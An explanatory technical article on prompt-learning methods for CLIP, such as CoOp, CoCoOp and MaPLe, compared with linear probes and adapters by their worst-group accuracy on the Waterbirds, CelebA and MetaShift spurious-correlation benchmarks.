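# Prompt learning for CLIP and its effect on worst-group accuracy

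## CLIP classifiers, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

Prompt learning adapts CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, to a particular classification task with little compute. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes. Prompt learning leaves the model unchanged and replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few learned vectors called a soft prompt. This often raises accuracy on the task considerably, but it is unclear which cues the vectors pick up. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a classifier can do well by relying on the water, and it will then fail on a duck in a forest. Researchers measure this kind of failure with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the part of the data where the classifier does worst.

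Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They found that CLIP without any task-specific training was much more robust than models of equal accuracy trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training CLIP on a small labelled dataset might preserve or remove that advantage.

### How a phrase becomes a classifier

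CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (an embedding) and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step they took 32,768 pairs, computed the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusted both encoders to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatched ones less so. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

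Classification reuses this matching with a much shorter list of texts. The user writes one text per class, and the model picks the text that fits the image best. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $w_k$ for the embedding of the text for class $k$, out of $K$ classes. The probability of class $j$ is then

$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x), w_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(f(x), w_k)/\tau)}.$$

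The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply small differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07. It caps $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01. Suppose an image has cosine 0.26 with the waterbird text and 0.23 with the landbird text. The model gives "waterbird" a probability of about 61% at a temperature of 0.07 and about 95% at 0.01. The predicted class is the same at both temperatures, but the temperature matters more once training begins, because the loss depends on the probabilities.

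With two classes and all vectors scaled to length 1, CLIP assigns an image to class 1 exactly when the dot product $f(x) \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$ is positive. This is a linear classifier whose coefficients come from the text encoder instead of labelled examples. The image embedding encodes scenery as well as birds, so the background affects the decision to the extent that $w_1 - w_2$ points along the directions that encode scenery. The word "waterbird" is partly about water, so its embedding may well point partly towards lake scenery even before any training on the task.

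The wording of the text therefore matters. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with "boxer", which is a dog in a dataset of pets and an athlete elsewhere. Captions on the internet are also seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues therefore chose "A photo of a {label}." as the default, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the bare name. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. These phrases are called hand-written prompts, and CLIP used with them and with no training on the task is called a zero-shot classifier. Typical prompts for the datasets below are "a type of bird, a photo of a {class}." for birds and "a photo of a celebrity with {class}." for hair colour, both used in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

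OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes. Studies of worst-group accuracy often use two of them, one with a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) as its image encoder and a larger one with a Vision Transformer called ViT-L/14. The two models' scores can differ a lot on the same task.

### Groups, and the accuracy of the worst one

A spurious attribute is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it, like the water behind a waterbird. The standard way of testing for reliance on one comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divide the data into groups, one for each combination of a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. If $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the share of test images in group $g$ that the classifier gets right,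 then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \pi_g\, \mathrm{Acc}_g,$$

where the weights $\pi_g$ add up to 1. The worst-group figure has no weights in it, so a group of 56 images counts for as much as a group of 3,498.

Many papers also report the gap, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}$. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it as a measure of robustness alongside worst-group accuracy. A small gap is a good result only when worst-group accuracy is also high, because a classifier that guesses at random in every group has a gap of about zero.

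In the usual setting, every group appears in the training, validation and test sets, but in unequal proportions. A classifier that fails on waterbirds on land has seen examples of them in training, unlike a classifier tested on wholly unfamiliar data.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. The table gives the number of images in each group. The Waterbirds and CelebA counts come from Rudner, Zhang and colleagues' *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the MetaShift counts come from Zhu and colleagues.

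| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
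| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| MetaShift | Cat indoors | 630 | 34.6% | 345 |
| | Cat outdoors | 153 | 8.4% | 65 |
| | Dog indoors | 402 | 22.1% | 191 |
| | Dog outdoors | 635 | 34.9% | 273 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other birds "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of each kind has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between water and land, which leaves enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known error that labels three landbird species as waterbirds,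 so a classifier that identifies those birds correctly is scored as wrong.

CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute because about 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everyone else right would still be 99.1% accurate.

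The shortcut in Waterbirds involves only scenery, but in CelebA a classifier can use a person's gender as evidence of their hair colour, which makes its errors a question of social bias. The errors fall on people who do not fit the pattern for their gender, so two people with the same hair can get different answers because one is a man. Sagawa and colleagues give two reasons to care about rare groups, equity and misleading cues, and both apply to CelebA. A wrong hair colour does little harm, but the same mechanism could operate in a classifier whose answers people depend on, and average accuracy would hide it there too.

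MetaShift is the messiest of the three. Liang and Zou's *MetaShift* (2022) is a collection of 12,868 sets of natural images from 410 classes, sorted by context. Robustness papers mostly use one small part of it, a cat-versus-dog classification task in which cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. Liang and Zou's code generates this part, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of twenty training methods, uses it in that form. The reported counts still vary. *Change is Hard* lists 2,276 training images with 196 in the smallest group, while Zhu and colleagues list 1,820 and 153, though both have 874 test images. The smaller training set is almost exactly four fifths the size of the larger, which suggests that someone held out a fifth of the images.

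Other papers use the name MetaShift for a different version of the dataset. In *HSFM* (2026), the training cats appear with sofas and beds, the training dogs with benches and bikes, and all the test animals with shelves. None of the test groups occurs in training, so scores on this version measure something different from scores on the indoor and outdoor version. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, excludes MetaShift because several of the cat and dog images were labelled with the wrong animal or object. Its examples involve shelves, sofas, beds and bikes, so the problem applies most directly to the version in *HSFM*, but it is also a reason to be cautious about small differences on the indoor and outdoor version.

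### A classifier that looks only at the background

Take a classifier for Waterbirds that ignores the bird. It answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water and "landbird" whenever it sees land. On the training set it gets the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 3,498 landbirds on land right, and the other 240 images wrong:

$$\frac{1{,}057 + 3{,}498}{4{,}795} = 95.0\%.$$

On the test set, the same rule correctly classifies 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds out of 5,794 images, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Its accuracy is 100% in the two groups where bird and background match and 0% in the two where they don't, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

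Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (an ordinary image model, not CLIP) on Waterbirds using empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which minimises the average loss over all training examples. After a single pass through the data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. Training for much longer raised these figures to 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Perfect training accuracy in a rare group therefore does not show that a classifier has learned to recognise that group, because it may have memorised the examples.

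The same exercise on the other datasets shows that the shortcuts differ in strength. In CelebA, answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right for only 55.1% of the training images. Answering "not blond" for everybody is right for 85.1%, because blond hair is uncommon. Gender is useful there mainly in doubtful cases, since 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. Blond men are therefore at a disadvantage both because blond hair is the rarer class and because it is less common among men. In MetaShift, "indoors means cat" is right for 69.5% of training images, so the shortcut is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds, which is right for 95.0%.

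Results from ordinary training fit this picture reasonably well. *Change is Hard*, which again used a non-CLIP ResNet-50, reports worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds, 57.6% on CelebA and 82.1% on MetaShift. A method that barely changes worst-group accuracy on MetaShift has not necessarily failed, because there is less room for improvement.

### What "average accuracy" averages

The background-only classifier gets 50% of the Waterbirds test images right, but many papers would report its accuracy as 95.0%. This figure comes from the method of Sagawa and colleagues, who compute accuracy in each test group and then weight the groups by their share of the *training* set. The weighting undoes the artificial balance of the test set and estimates performance on data like the training data. In the formula above, it sets $\pi_g$ to the percentages in the table's fourth column. The two mismatched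 groups then have a combined weight of 5%, so getting every image in them wrong lowers the reported accuracy by 5 points.

Papers differ in how they compute average accuracy. *Change is Hard* defines it as accuracy over all test samples and separately reports an "adjusted" accuracy that weights all groups equally. In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) keep the training-set weights but also report the unweighted mean over groups, arguing that large groups otherwise dominate the score.

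The weights used to average accuracy across groups can matter more than the method under test. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives results for ordinary training under two sets of weights. On Waterbirds, average accuracy is 98.1% when groups are weighted by their share of the training set and 88.1% when they are weighted equally. On CelebA, the averages are 95.3% and 81.2%. Worst-group accuracy is 70.7% on Waterbirds and 44.9% on CelebA under either weighting, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shrinks from 27 points to 17 for the same classifier.

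On CelebA and MetaShift, average accuracy is nearly the same whether it is the share of test images classified correctly or the group accuracies weighted by training-set proportions, because the test sets are about as imbalanced as the training sets. On Waterbirds the two methods give different results, so averages and gaps from different papers are comparable only if the papers weight the groups the same way. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the weighting, but it is measured on few images. Changing the prediction for one blond man moves the CelebA figure by over half a point, and changing it for one outdoor cat moves the MetaShift figure by 1.5 points.

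## What prompt learning, linear probes and adapters each train

CLIP's prediction depends on the image embedding $f(x)$ and one text embedding $w_k$ per class. Prompt learning changes the text embeddings by training part of the text encoder's input. An adapter usually changes the image embedding. A linear probe discards the text embeddings and trains new class vectors from labelled images. These methods all keep OpenAI's encoder weights fixed, but they differ in how many parameters they train and how freely those parameters can move the boundary between classes.

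### CoOp: trained vectors in place of words

CoOp (Context Optimization) is the basic form of prompt learning for CLIP. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* to avoid searching for good prompt wording by hand. Just adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

CLIP splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors have 512 numbers in the ResNet-50 version and 768 in ViT-L/14. A transformer processes the sequence, and its output at the end-of-text position, after a normalisation and a linear projection, becomes the text embedding. The transformer will accept any vectors of the right length, whether or not they belong to real tokens. CoOp uses this freedom. Its input for class $k$ is

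$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_k],$$

where $c_k$ stands for the ordinary token vectors of the class name and $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ are free. If $T$ is the frozen text encoder, the text embedding is $w_k = T(t_k)$, and the formula for the class probabilities stays the same. Zhou and colleagues mostly used $M = 16$ and started the vectors from small random numbers. They also tried putting the class name in the middle of the sequence, which gave similar results.

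Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, averaged over the labelled images. With two classes, the gradient for one image has a simple form. Write $y$ for the true class and $o$ for the other one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m} = -\frac{1 - p(y \mid x)}{\tau}\; \frac{\partial}{\partial v_m}\Big[\cos(f(x), T(t_y)) - \cos(f(x), T(t_o))\Big].$$

Each training step moves the vectors so that the true class's text becomes more similar to the image, relative to the other class's text. Backpropagation finds the direction by working back from the similarities through every layer of the text encoder to its input. This calculation uses the encoder's weights but does not change them.

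The formula also shows how prompt learning can pick up a spurious attribute. For an image of a waterbird on a lake, the loss falls if the waterbird text embedding moves towards the bird or towards the lake. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so moving towards lakes lowers the loss on nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues mentioned the risk that CoOp would learn spurious correlations, but they tested it on new kinds of images and did not measure accuracy for each group.

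The factor $1 - p(y \mid x)$ shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, and how soon it shrinks depends on the temperature $\tau$. If the true class leads by 0.1 in cosine similarity, the factor is about 0.00005 at $\tau = 0.01$, so the image has almost no further influence. At $\tau = 0.033$ it is about 0.05. Jiang and colleagues give their temperature as 30. Dividing by 30 would make all classes almost equally probable, so they probably multiplied by it, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.033$. Common and easy images then keep influencing the prompt for much longer than at $\tau = 0.01$. Two studies can therefore both train "CoOp" and still weight the groups differently.

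### Shared and class-specific vectors

The vectors in the formula above are the same for every class. CoOp also has a class-specific version, in which class $k$ has its own vectors $v_1^k, \ldots, v_M^k$. Zhou and colleagues found that shared vectors did better on average, especially with fewer than eight labelled images per class. Class-specific vectors did better on textures, satellite images and some fine-grained tasks such as telling car models apart.

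Whether the vectors are shared or class-specific could matter for spurious attributes. If a change to the shared vectors shifts both normalised text embeddings by the same amount, the boundary between the two classes doesn't move. Shared vectors affect the boundary only through how they interact with each class name inside the text encoder. Class-specific vectors can directly add something like "lake" to one class and something like "forest" to the other. That should make the shortcut easier to learn, although training a shared prompt may well produce it too. In robustness studies, Phan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues share the vectors, while Zhu and colleagues give each class or group its own.

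Reading a soft prompt does not reveal whether it has learned to use the background, so measuring accuracy for each group is a more dependable check. Zhou and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entry closest to each trained vector. For a dataset of pets, the matches included "fluffy" and "paw", but most had no clear connection with the task, and the sequences made no sense as phrases. When they started training from the words "a photo of a", the closest entries afterwards were mostly still those words. They drew no firm conclusion, since the nearest word may not mean the same thing as the vector.

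The detour through the text encoder does seem to help average accuracy. With 16 labelled images per class from ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of training CLIP:

| What training changes | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written prompt) | 58.2% |
| A linear probe on the image features | 55.9% |
| A layer added after the text encoder | 58.9% |
| An offset added to the text encoder's output | 60.9% |
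| The whole image encoder | 18.3% |
| The prompt vectors (CoOp) | 63.0% |

The offset and CoOp both change the text embeddings, but only CoOp does so by changing the text encoder's input, so the encoder limits which embeddings its vectors can produce. These are averages from a task with 1,000 classes and little data. Waterbirds has two classes and thousands of images, so the ranking may not hold there.

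### CoCoOp: a different prompt for each image

A CoOp prompt is the same for every image. The same team, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that such prompts did badly on classes that were missing from training, and proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) in response. It adds a small network $h_\theta$, the Meta-Net, which takes the image embedding as input and outputs one vector with the length of a token vector. CoCoOp adds this vector to every part of the soft prompt:

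$$v_m(x) = v_m + h_\theta(f(x)), \qquad t_k(x) = [v_1(x), \ldots, v_M(x), c_k].$$

The Meta-Net has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its hidden layer is one-sixteenth as wide as its input. Training updates the Meta-Net and the vectors $v_m$ together.

Because the text embeddings now depend on the image, the classifier is no longer linear in $f(x)$. The prompt for a bird on a lake can differ from the prompt for the same bird in a forest. The Meta-Net could in principle use this to correct for the background, but ordinary training does little to encourage it, since relying on the background already works for most of the training images.

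It is also uncertain how much the method depends on the image. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests this by replacing the Meta-Net's input. One variant uses a single fixed vector of random noise, so the network's output is the same for every image. After training, this variant is a CoOp prompt that was trained in an unusual way. Another variant uses text features of each class, so the prompt differs between classes but not between images.

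### Staying close to the hand-written prompt

Several other methods try to limit what a soft prompt can lose by tying it to the zero-shot classifier. KgCoOp, from *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), keeps CoOp's vectors and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{KgCoOp}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert w_k - w_k^{\text{hand}} \right\rVert^2,$$

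where $w_k^{\text{hand}}$ is the embedding of the hand-written prompt for class $k$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives CoOp, and a very large $\lambda$ gives something close to the zero-shot classifier.

ProGrad changes the gradient instead of the loss. At each step it computes the usual gradient and a second one that would bring the predictions closer to those of the zero-shot classifier. When the two conflict, it removes the component of the usual gradient that points against the second. PromptSRC trains vectors in both encoders and penalises departures from the original CLIP in the image embeddings, the text embeddings and the predicted probabilities. It also averages the prompts from different stages of training.

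These methods preserve the zero-shot classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the hand-written text for "waterbird" is already associated with lakes, penalizing departures from that text will preserve the association. The penalty should help the worst group mainly where ordinary prompt training would have made that group's accuracy worse.

### MaPLe: trained vectors in both encoders

CoOp, CoCoOp and KgCoOp do not change the image embedding. In *MaPLe*, Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) argued that training only the text side adapts half the model, and they also added vectors to the image encoder. Their method needs a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as the text encoder processes tokens.

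MaPLe inserts new trained vectors at each of the first nine layers of the text encoder, two per layer. A linear map $F_i$ turns the text vectors $P_i$ at layer $i$ into vectors for the same layer of the image encoder:

$$\tilde{P}_i = F_i(P_i).$$

MaPLe trains a set of text vectors and the maps that convert them into inputs for the image encoder, so changing the text vectors adjusts the inputs to both encoders. In the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the text vectors contain 9,216 numbers. Each map turns 512 numbers into 768, and the nine maps together have about 3.5 million weights, so nearly all of MaPLe's trained parameters are in the maps.

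MaPLe can change what the image embedding $f(x)$ encodes, whereas CoOp can only change how much weight the classifier gives to the information already in it. This is the important difference for spurious attributes, because MaPLe could in principle weaken or strengthen the information about scenery in $f(x)$.

### The linear probe

A linear probe does without the text encoder. It gives each class a score

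$$s_k(x) = \beta_k \cdot f(x) + b_k,$$

turns the scores into probabilities, and trains the class vectors $\beta_k$ and offsets $b_k$ with the same cross-entropy loss. The labels are just numbers to it, so the meaning of "waterbird" has to come entirely from the labelled images. CoOp begins with the class name, and its text embeddings remain outputs of the text encoder however long training goes on. With two classes and fixed vectors, CoOp's boundary is also linear in the image embedding, so a probe can reproduce any boundary that CoOp can reach, while the reverse need not hold.

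Papers differ in what they call a linear probe. Radford and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and used validation data to choose the penalty's strength from 96 values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$. For the Vision Transformer models, they trained the probe on the features just before the projection into the shared image-text space. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, trained their probes on the final embeddings, without bias terms. A strong penalty keeps the weights small and can stop a probe from fitting rare examples exactly, so a probe's worst-group accuracy may depend on these details.

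### The adapter

An adapter keeps the hand-written prompts and transforms the image embedding before comparing it with them. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, used a small network with a narrow middle layer, which makes it a "bottleneck" adapter, and mixed its output with the original embedding:

$$A(f) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 f), \qquad f^{*}(x) = \alpha\, A(f(x)) + (1 - \alpha)\, f(x).$$

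Training changes only $W_1$ and $W_2$. The ReLU lets the adapter learn nonlinear boundaries, unlike a linear probe. The residual ratio $\alpha$ sets how much of the trained output to use. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the zero-shot classifier, and at $\alpha = 1$ the classifier uses only the adapter's output. A small ratio thus keeps image embeddings close to CLIP's originals, much as KgCoOp's penalty does for text embeddings.

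$\alpha$ is hard to choose when labelled data are scarce. Gao and colleagues searched over values for each dataset and reported the best result, which probably favours their method in the comparison with CoOp. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that users typically train with $\alpha$ at 1 and tune it afterwards. It calls sensitivity to $\alpha$ a bottleneck because small datasets often lack a large validation set for tuning.

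Zhang and Ré avoided the problem by leaving out the mixing step, so their adapter's output fully replaces the image embedding. Zhu and colleagues also left it out, and added a second small network that transforms the text embeddings. Both studies tested adapters without the step that keeps them close to the zero-shot classifier, so the adapters' scores are weaker evidence about CLIP-Adapter as Gao and colleagues designed it.

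### How many numbers each method trains

The table compares the methods on a two-class task, such as Waterbirds, for the two encoders that Phan and colleagues used. The larger is a version of ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without offsets | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| CoOp, 16 shared vectors | 8,192 | 12,288 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors per class | 16,384 | 24,576 |
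| Adapter of Zhang and Ré, 128 hidden units | 263,424 | 197,632 |
| Adapter of Gao and colleagues, 256 hidden units | 524,288 | 393,216 |

The probe's parameter count is the length of the image embedding (1,024 for ResNet-50, 768 for ViT-L/14) times two classes. The larger encoder, ViT-L/14, needs a smaller probe because its image embedding is shorter, but a larger prompt because its token vectors are longer. Phan and colleagues list 524,288 parameters for an ordinary adapter on both encoders. That number matches a network with 256 hidden units on the ResNet-50 embedding. The same network on the ViT-L/14 embedding would have 393,216 weights, the figure in the table. Jiang and colleagues give "<4096" for their prompts, which is too low in some cases. They used 12 vectors on CelebA, which come to 6,144 parameters for ResNet-50 and 9,216 for ViT-L/14.

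A shared CoOp prompt has four times as many trained parameters as a linear probe on ResNet-50, but it has less freedom in where it can put the boundary because all 8,192 parameters act through the frozen text encoder. The probe's parameter count grows with the number of classes, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it would need 1,024,000 weights, while the shared prompt would still need only 8,192.

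CoCoOp trains more parameters than CoOp because it adds a Meta-Net. On ViT-B/16 with four prompt vectors, Zhou and colleagues counted 2,048 trained parameters for CoOp and 34,816 for CoCoOp. To test whether size alone explained CoCoOp's better results on unseen classes, they also trained CoOp with 60 vectors, or 30,720 parameters. It did worse than CoOp with four vectors.

### What training costs

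If the image encoder is frozen and each image is cropped the same way every time, the image embeddings can be computed once and stored. Training a linear probe or an adapter then takes only small matrix multiplications. CoOp can use the stored embeddings too, but each training step must still run one text per class through the text encoder and backpropagate through it. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer probes. Zhang and Ré raise a related problem, that repeated passes through a model can become expensive for people who can reach it only through a commercial interface.

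With two classes, the extra work is modest. A CoOp step on a batch of 64 images processes two texts, because all the images share them. CoCoOp makes a separate pair of texts for each image, so the same step processes 128. Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp on one image at a time to keep it within a GPU's memory. CoCoOp is also slower after training. A separate paper, *DeCoOp*, reported running times on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, of 14.1 seconds for CoOp and 62.0 seconds for CoCoOp. MaPLe takes a lot of computation for a different reason. It changes the image encoder's input at several layers, so stored image embeddings can't be used during training.

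Jiang and colleagues measured training times on ViT-L/14 with stored image embeddings. The five methods they compared are all designed to correct for group imbalance, so the table has no entry for plain CoOp or a plain linear probe. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, BPA reweights clusters of similar images, and AFR gives more weight to images on which an ordinary classifier does poorly. DPT, their own method, reweights groups predicted by CLIP.

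| Method | What it trains | Waterbirds (min) | CelebA (min) | MetaShift (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Linear probe | 3.3 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| DPT | Soft prompt | 4.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GroupDRO | Soft prompt | 5.2 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| BPA | Soft prompt | 7.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive adapter | Adapter | 30.0 | 270.0 | 20.0 |

The probe was fastest on Waterbirds, but DPT and GroupDRO were faster on the other two datasets. Passing two texts through the encoder evidently takes so little time that other parts of a method can affect the total more. The adapter's long times are weak evidence about adapters in general, because Zhang and Ré train this one with a contrastive loss that compares each chosen image with many others, and Jiang and colleagues did not limit it to the 50 passes through the data that they used for the other methods.

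CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, but DPT took only twice as long on it. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images on CelebA and 64 on Waterbirds, so one pass through the data takes about 159 steps on CelebA and 75 on Waterbirds. The text encoder's work depends on the number of steps, not the number of images, so we would expect a ratio of about two if that work took most of the time. MetaShift fits this explanation less well, because it has fewer than half as many steps as Waterbirds but took three quarters of the time.

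Implementation seems to affect training time at least as much as the choice between a prompt and a probe. DPT takes 4.7 minutes to train on Waterbirds, or 5.6 seconds per pass through the data. Phan and colleagues report about 0.3 seconds per pass for prompt tuning with CLIP on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

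## Theoretical reasons a learned prompt might keep or lose robustness

CoOp leaves the image embedding unchanged, trains only a few thousand parameters, and takes its class weights from a frozen text encoder. These constraints suggest that a learned prompt should keep much of the zero-shot classifier's robustness. But the text encoder can represent backgrounds such as lakes as well as objects such as birds, and ordinary training gives rare groups very little weight, so a learned prompt could still come to rely on the background.

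### Reasons to expect protection

A frozen image encoder retains what it encodes about birds during prompt learning, and that information is good enough for the task. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings with GroupDRO and reached 93.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A prompt that misclassifies waterbirds on land is therefore failing to use information that the embedding contains.

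The small number of trained parameters should limit overfitting. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, made this precise for prompts that consist of real words. Suppose each of $K$ class prompts has $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and there are $n$ training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such prompt satisfies

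$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{LK \ln |V| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $r$ is the error on the training images and $R$ is the error on new images from the same distribution. A tighter version replaces the count of possible prompts with the probability that a language model assigns to the chosen one. On ImageNet it guarantees an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the true figure.

The guarantee bounds average error and is almost uninformative about a rare group. With CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, four-token prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term on Waterbirds is 9.7 points for all 4,795 training images, but 89 points for the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The background-only classifier easily satisfies the bound, even though its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The analysis does not cover soft prompts, because their vectors vary continuously and there is no finite set to count.

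The text encoder's constraint on the class weights has more direct support. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, gave random wrong labels to some of the training images and compared several ways of training CLIP. These are their results on a dataset of pet breeds, with a ResNet-50 and 16 images per class:

| What training changes | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, half the labels wrong |
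|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, random start | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| Linear probe, starting from CLIP's text embeddings | 81.5% | 44.2% |
| The whole text encoder | 84.4% | 41.2% |
| The class-name vectors | 85.0% | 53.2% |
| The soft prompt and the class-name vectors | 85.4% | 50.5% |
| The soft prompt only | 87.9% | 73.1% |

The second probe starts from good text embeddings and still loses 37 points, so that starting point is not enough. The protection seems to need both a frozen text encoder and fixed class names. Wu and colleagues also compared gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled images, and found that wrong labels had relatively less influence on a prompt than on a probe.

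It is less clear that this robustness to noise carries over to spurious attributes. Random errors follow no pattern that a prompt shared by all classes could express, but such a prompt could express "waterbirds are on water". When Wu and colleagues replaced the random errors with the wrong labels that zero-shot CLIP rates most likely, the prompt's accuracy fell further, from 73.1% to 66.6%, though it stayed well above the probe's. Robustness to noise could also do harm here. A classifier that relies on scenery can't easily distinguish the 56 waterbirds on land from mislabelled landbirds, so a method that discounts outliers may discount those waterbirds too.

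*From What to How* (2025) studied spurious features in CLIP directly. It searched for components that contribute unexpectedly to the model's ImageNet predictions, and tested whether the model could distinguish real members of a class from misleading images. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but did worse when class names were ambiguous or images contained written words. These results come from hand-written prompts, so they show the robustness a prompt starts with, but not how much of it remains after training.

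### A learned prompt as a restricted linear classifier

With two classes, CLIP's decision is the sign of $u \cdot f(x)$, where $u = w_1 - w_2$. Training a CoOp prompt therefore amounts to choosing one $u$ for all images. A linear probe can use any $u$. CoOp with shared vectors can use only members of the set

$$U = \{\, T([v_1,\ldots,v_M,c_1]) - T([v_1,\ldots,v_M,c_2]) \,\},$$

with the outputs of $T$ scaled to length 1 and the $v_m$ free to take any value.

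A simplified picture of the embedding shows when this restriction helps. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $a$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and suppose that

$$f(x) = y\,b + a\,s + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is the direction that encodes the bird and $s$ the direction that encodes the scenery. The score of a typical image is then $y\,(u \cdot b) + a\,(u \cdot s)$. When bird and background match, the two terms reinforce each other. When they conflict, the classifier is right only if $u \cdot b$ is larger than $u \cdot s$. The restriction to $U$ would guarantee robustness if it excluded every $u$ that weights scenery more heavily than birds.

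The text encoder can produce such directions. Setlur and colleagues used CLIP to classify the background, with "Bird in front of water." and "Bird in front of a forest." as the two class texts. Its accuracy was 96.3% on average and 90.6% in the worst group. Class texts about birds are also sensitive to scenery. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split the embeddings of a ViT-B/32 model into 50 concepts, used text descriptions to identify those that encode the background, and removed them, which raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example from ordinary photographs, in which CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, by the water around it.

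The argument still has a gap, because a CoOp prompt has to keep the class names. If the classes share context vectors, those vectors can approach the background direction only through whatever differs between "waterbird" and "landbird". They can probably do so, but none of these results proves it.

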